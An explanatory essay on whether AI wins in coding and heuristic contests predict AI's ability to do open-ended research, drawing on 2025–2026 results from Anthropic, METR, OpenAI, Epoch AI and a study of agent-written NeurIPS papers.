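Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that is much like a heuristic contest but uses real research code. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

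The company's own figures suggest that Claude went from slightly below that human mark to far above it within a year. Agents in heuristic contests went from 21st place to first in roughly the same period, so the two measures improved together.

The size of the speedup means little by itself, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs, and doesn't say how long Claude worked or how much faster a person would make the program with more time.

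Even a real 52-fold gain on this kind of work would have a limited effect on research as a whole, much as extra code has had a limited effect on software releases. If the work takes up a share p of researchers' time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose p, the share of research time that the gain speeds up, is one fifth (an invented figure). A 4-fold gain then makes research as a whole 1.18 times as fast, and a 52-fold gain makes it 1.24 times as fast. No gain, however large, can make it more than 1.25 times as fast.

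Anthropic also gave Claude agents the broader problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, closing 97% of the gap would mean reaching 79.4%.

Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, while *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes it with tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions are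 fair, and both would also fit a heuristic contest.

### Two research questions without a score

To test agents without a fixed score, Kirgis and colleagues used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about detecting changes in data like the hospital's, and the other was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

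The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents still did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic about the part of research that most resembles a contest. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

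The agents' early ideas were reasonable and much like the original authors'. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design couldn't exist, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

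A small experiment can easily miss a good idea. Suppose a new detector really beats the old one on 70% of datasets. With only ten datasets, it would need nine wins to pass the usual 5% significance test, and it would get them about 15% of the time. With 100 datasets, it would pass more than 99% of the time. A failed test in a contest usually means that something is wrong with the program, but a researcher has no judge to tell them whether the idea is bad or the experiment was too weak.

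AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The two agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had averaged 91% on three years of IOI problems. The model found a better dataset, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no new contribution. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can excel at contests and still fail at a research question.

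The evidence also comes from only two papers, and an agent that succeeded on 30% of such questions would fail both about half the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed.

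Anthropic has more data on research judgment, though they come from its own staff and its own AI judge. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. The judge preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

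### Time horizons and the "research intern"

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic's summary of METR's results, this "time horizon" rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

METR's result for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet measure how much further the newest models have gone. The horizon is also much shorter if a model has to succeed more often. At 80% reliability, it was 3.1 hours in early May.

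Extrapolations are very sensitive to the doubling time. If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Doubling every four months would turn 16 hours into 128 hours after a year, or about three working weeks. Doubling every seven months, the older rate, would give about 52 hours. Neither calculation shows whether a model could handle a month of research that has no clear test of success.

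In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman had set the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so his forecast was right by OpenAI's measurements.

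OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring. In its own data from the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's researchers ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek notes, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The claim is therefore believable as a description of a capable assistant, but it isn't evidence that AI can direct research.

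### Do forecasters use contest results?

The best-known timelines for automated research don't seem to rely on contests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes two common methods. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI, extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to a level it associates with an automated researcher. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, extrapolates METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be a "superhuman coder", then forecasts automated research from that point.

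Epoch AI thinks both methods rely too heavily on what is easy to measure. METR's tasks, for instance, leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. The objection applies even more strongly to contests, which are even easier to grade.

Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench* page follows one contest benchmark, but Epoch AI proposes tracking the automation of AI research by rating the work itself. The proposal divides AI research into over sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to deciding what to work on, and scores each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The scores are subjective, but they would show which parts of the job a better benchmark result covers.

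People who treat contests as evidence of broader ability tend to work on contest benchmarks or agents. Imajuku and colleagues call earlier contest benchmarks "leading indicators" of reasoning ability and hope ALE-Bench will serve the same purpose. Sakana AI presented its December win as part of the trend METR had found in longer tasks. They may be right, but both have an interest in contests being a good proxy.

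Contest wins may show progress only where a computer can check the answer. In 2026, AI made its biggest gains on training code and the supervision problem, which both had a score, and did badly on the two questions without one. Contests may instead be an early sign of general reasoning, in which case better research judgment should eventually follow. The rise from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test and the quality of the agents' first ideas in Kirgis and colleagues' study give this view some support, but the results of 2026 fit the first view better.

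But computers may become able to check more kinds of work. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, laboratories could use their verdicts as rewards, as they do with a contest judge's. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents never recommended acceptance when they reviewed their own papers. But one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

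It's also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most of it comes from incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If that's right, an AI could greatly speed up progress without choosing good research questions, and heuristic contests would be a better proxy than the two rejected papers suggest. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is incremental.

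### Is there a stable gap between contests and research?

| Date | Milestone | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Gold-level score on past IOI problems | OpenAI's own test |
| 2025 | AI-written papers pass peer review at a workshop and a major conference | Sakana AI and Intology, the developers |
| September 2025 | All 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals | Official ICPC judge |
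| December 2025 | First place in a live heuristic contest | AtCoder |
| By April 2026 | 52-fold speedup of training code | Anthropic's own test |
| April 2026 | Agents beat two researchers on a scored safety problem | Anthropic's own test |
| July 2026 | First place in both AtCoder finals | AtCoder |
| Summer 2026 | Original authors reject two agent-written papers | Kirgis and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Automated "research intern" | OpenAI's own measurements |

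OpenAI's research-intern claim came 19 months after its gold-level olympiad score, a year after the ICPC finals and about two months after the AtCoder finals. A forecaster could use any of these as the gap between contest skill and research skill. But Claude was far above the human mark on training code at least three months before an AI won the AtCoder finals, so in that case the research skill came first.

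Peer review makes the dates even less clear. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana AI's research system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the main conference of a language-research society accepted a paper that Intology's system produced with some human help. If these count as research milestones, research came before most of the contest wins, but Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons not to count them. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

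These gaps are too inconsistent to forecast from. The research dates depend heavily on when companies choose to run a test or announce a result. For research without a fixed score, Kirgis and colleagues' study gives no date of success, so a gap can't be measured. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, about 20 months after the AtCoder finals, but that is a company goal, not a date derived from contest results. Repeating the test on unpublished papers with each new generation of models would give forecasters a more relevant trend. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
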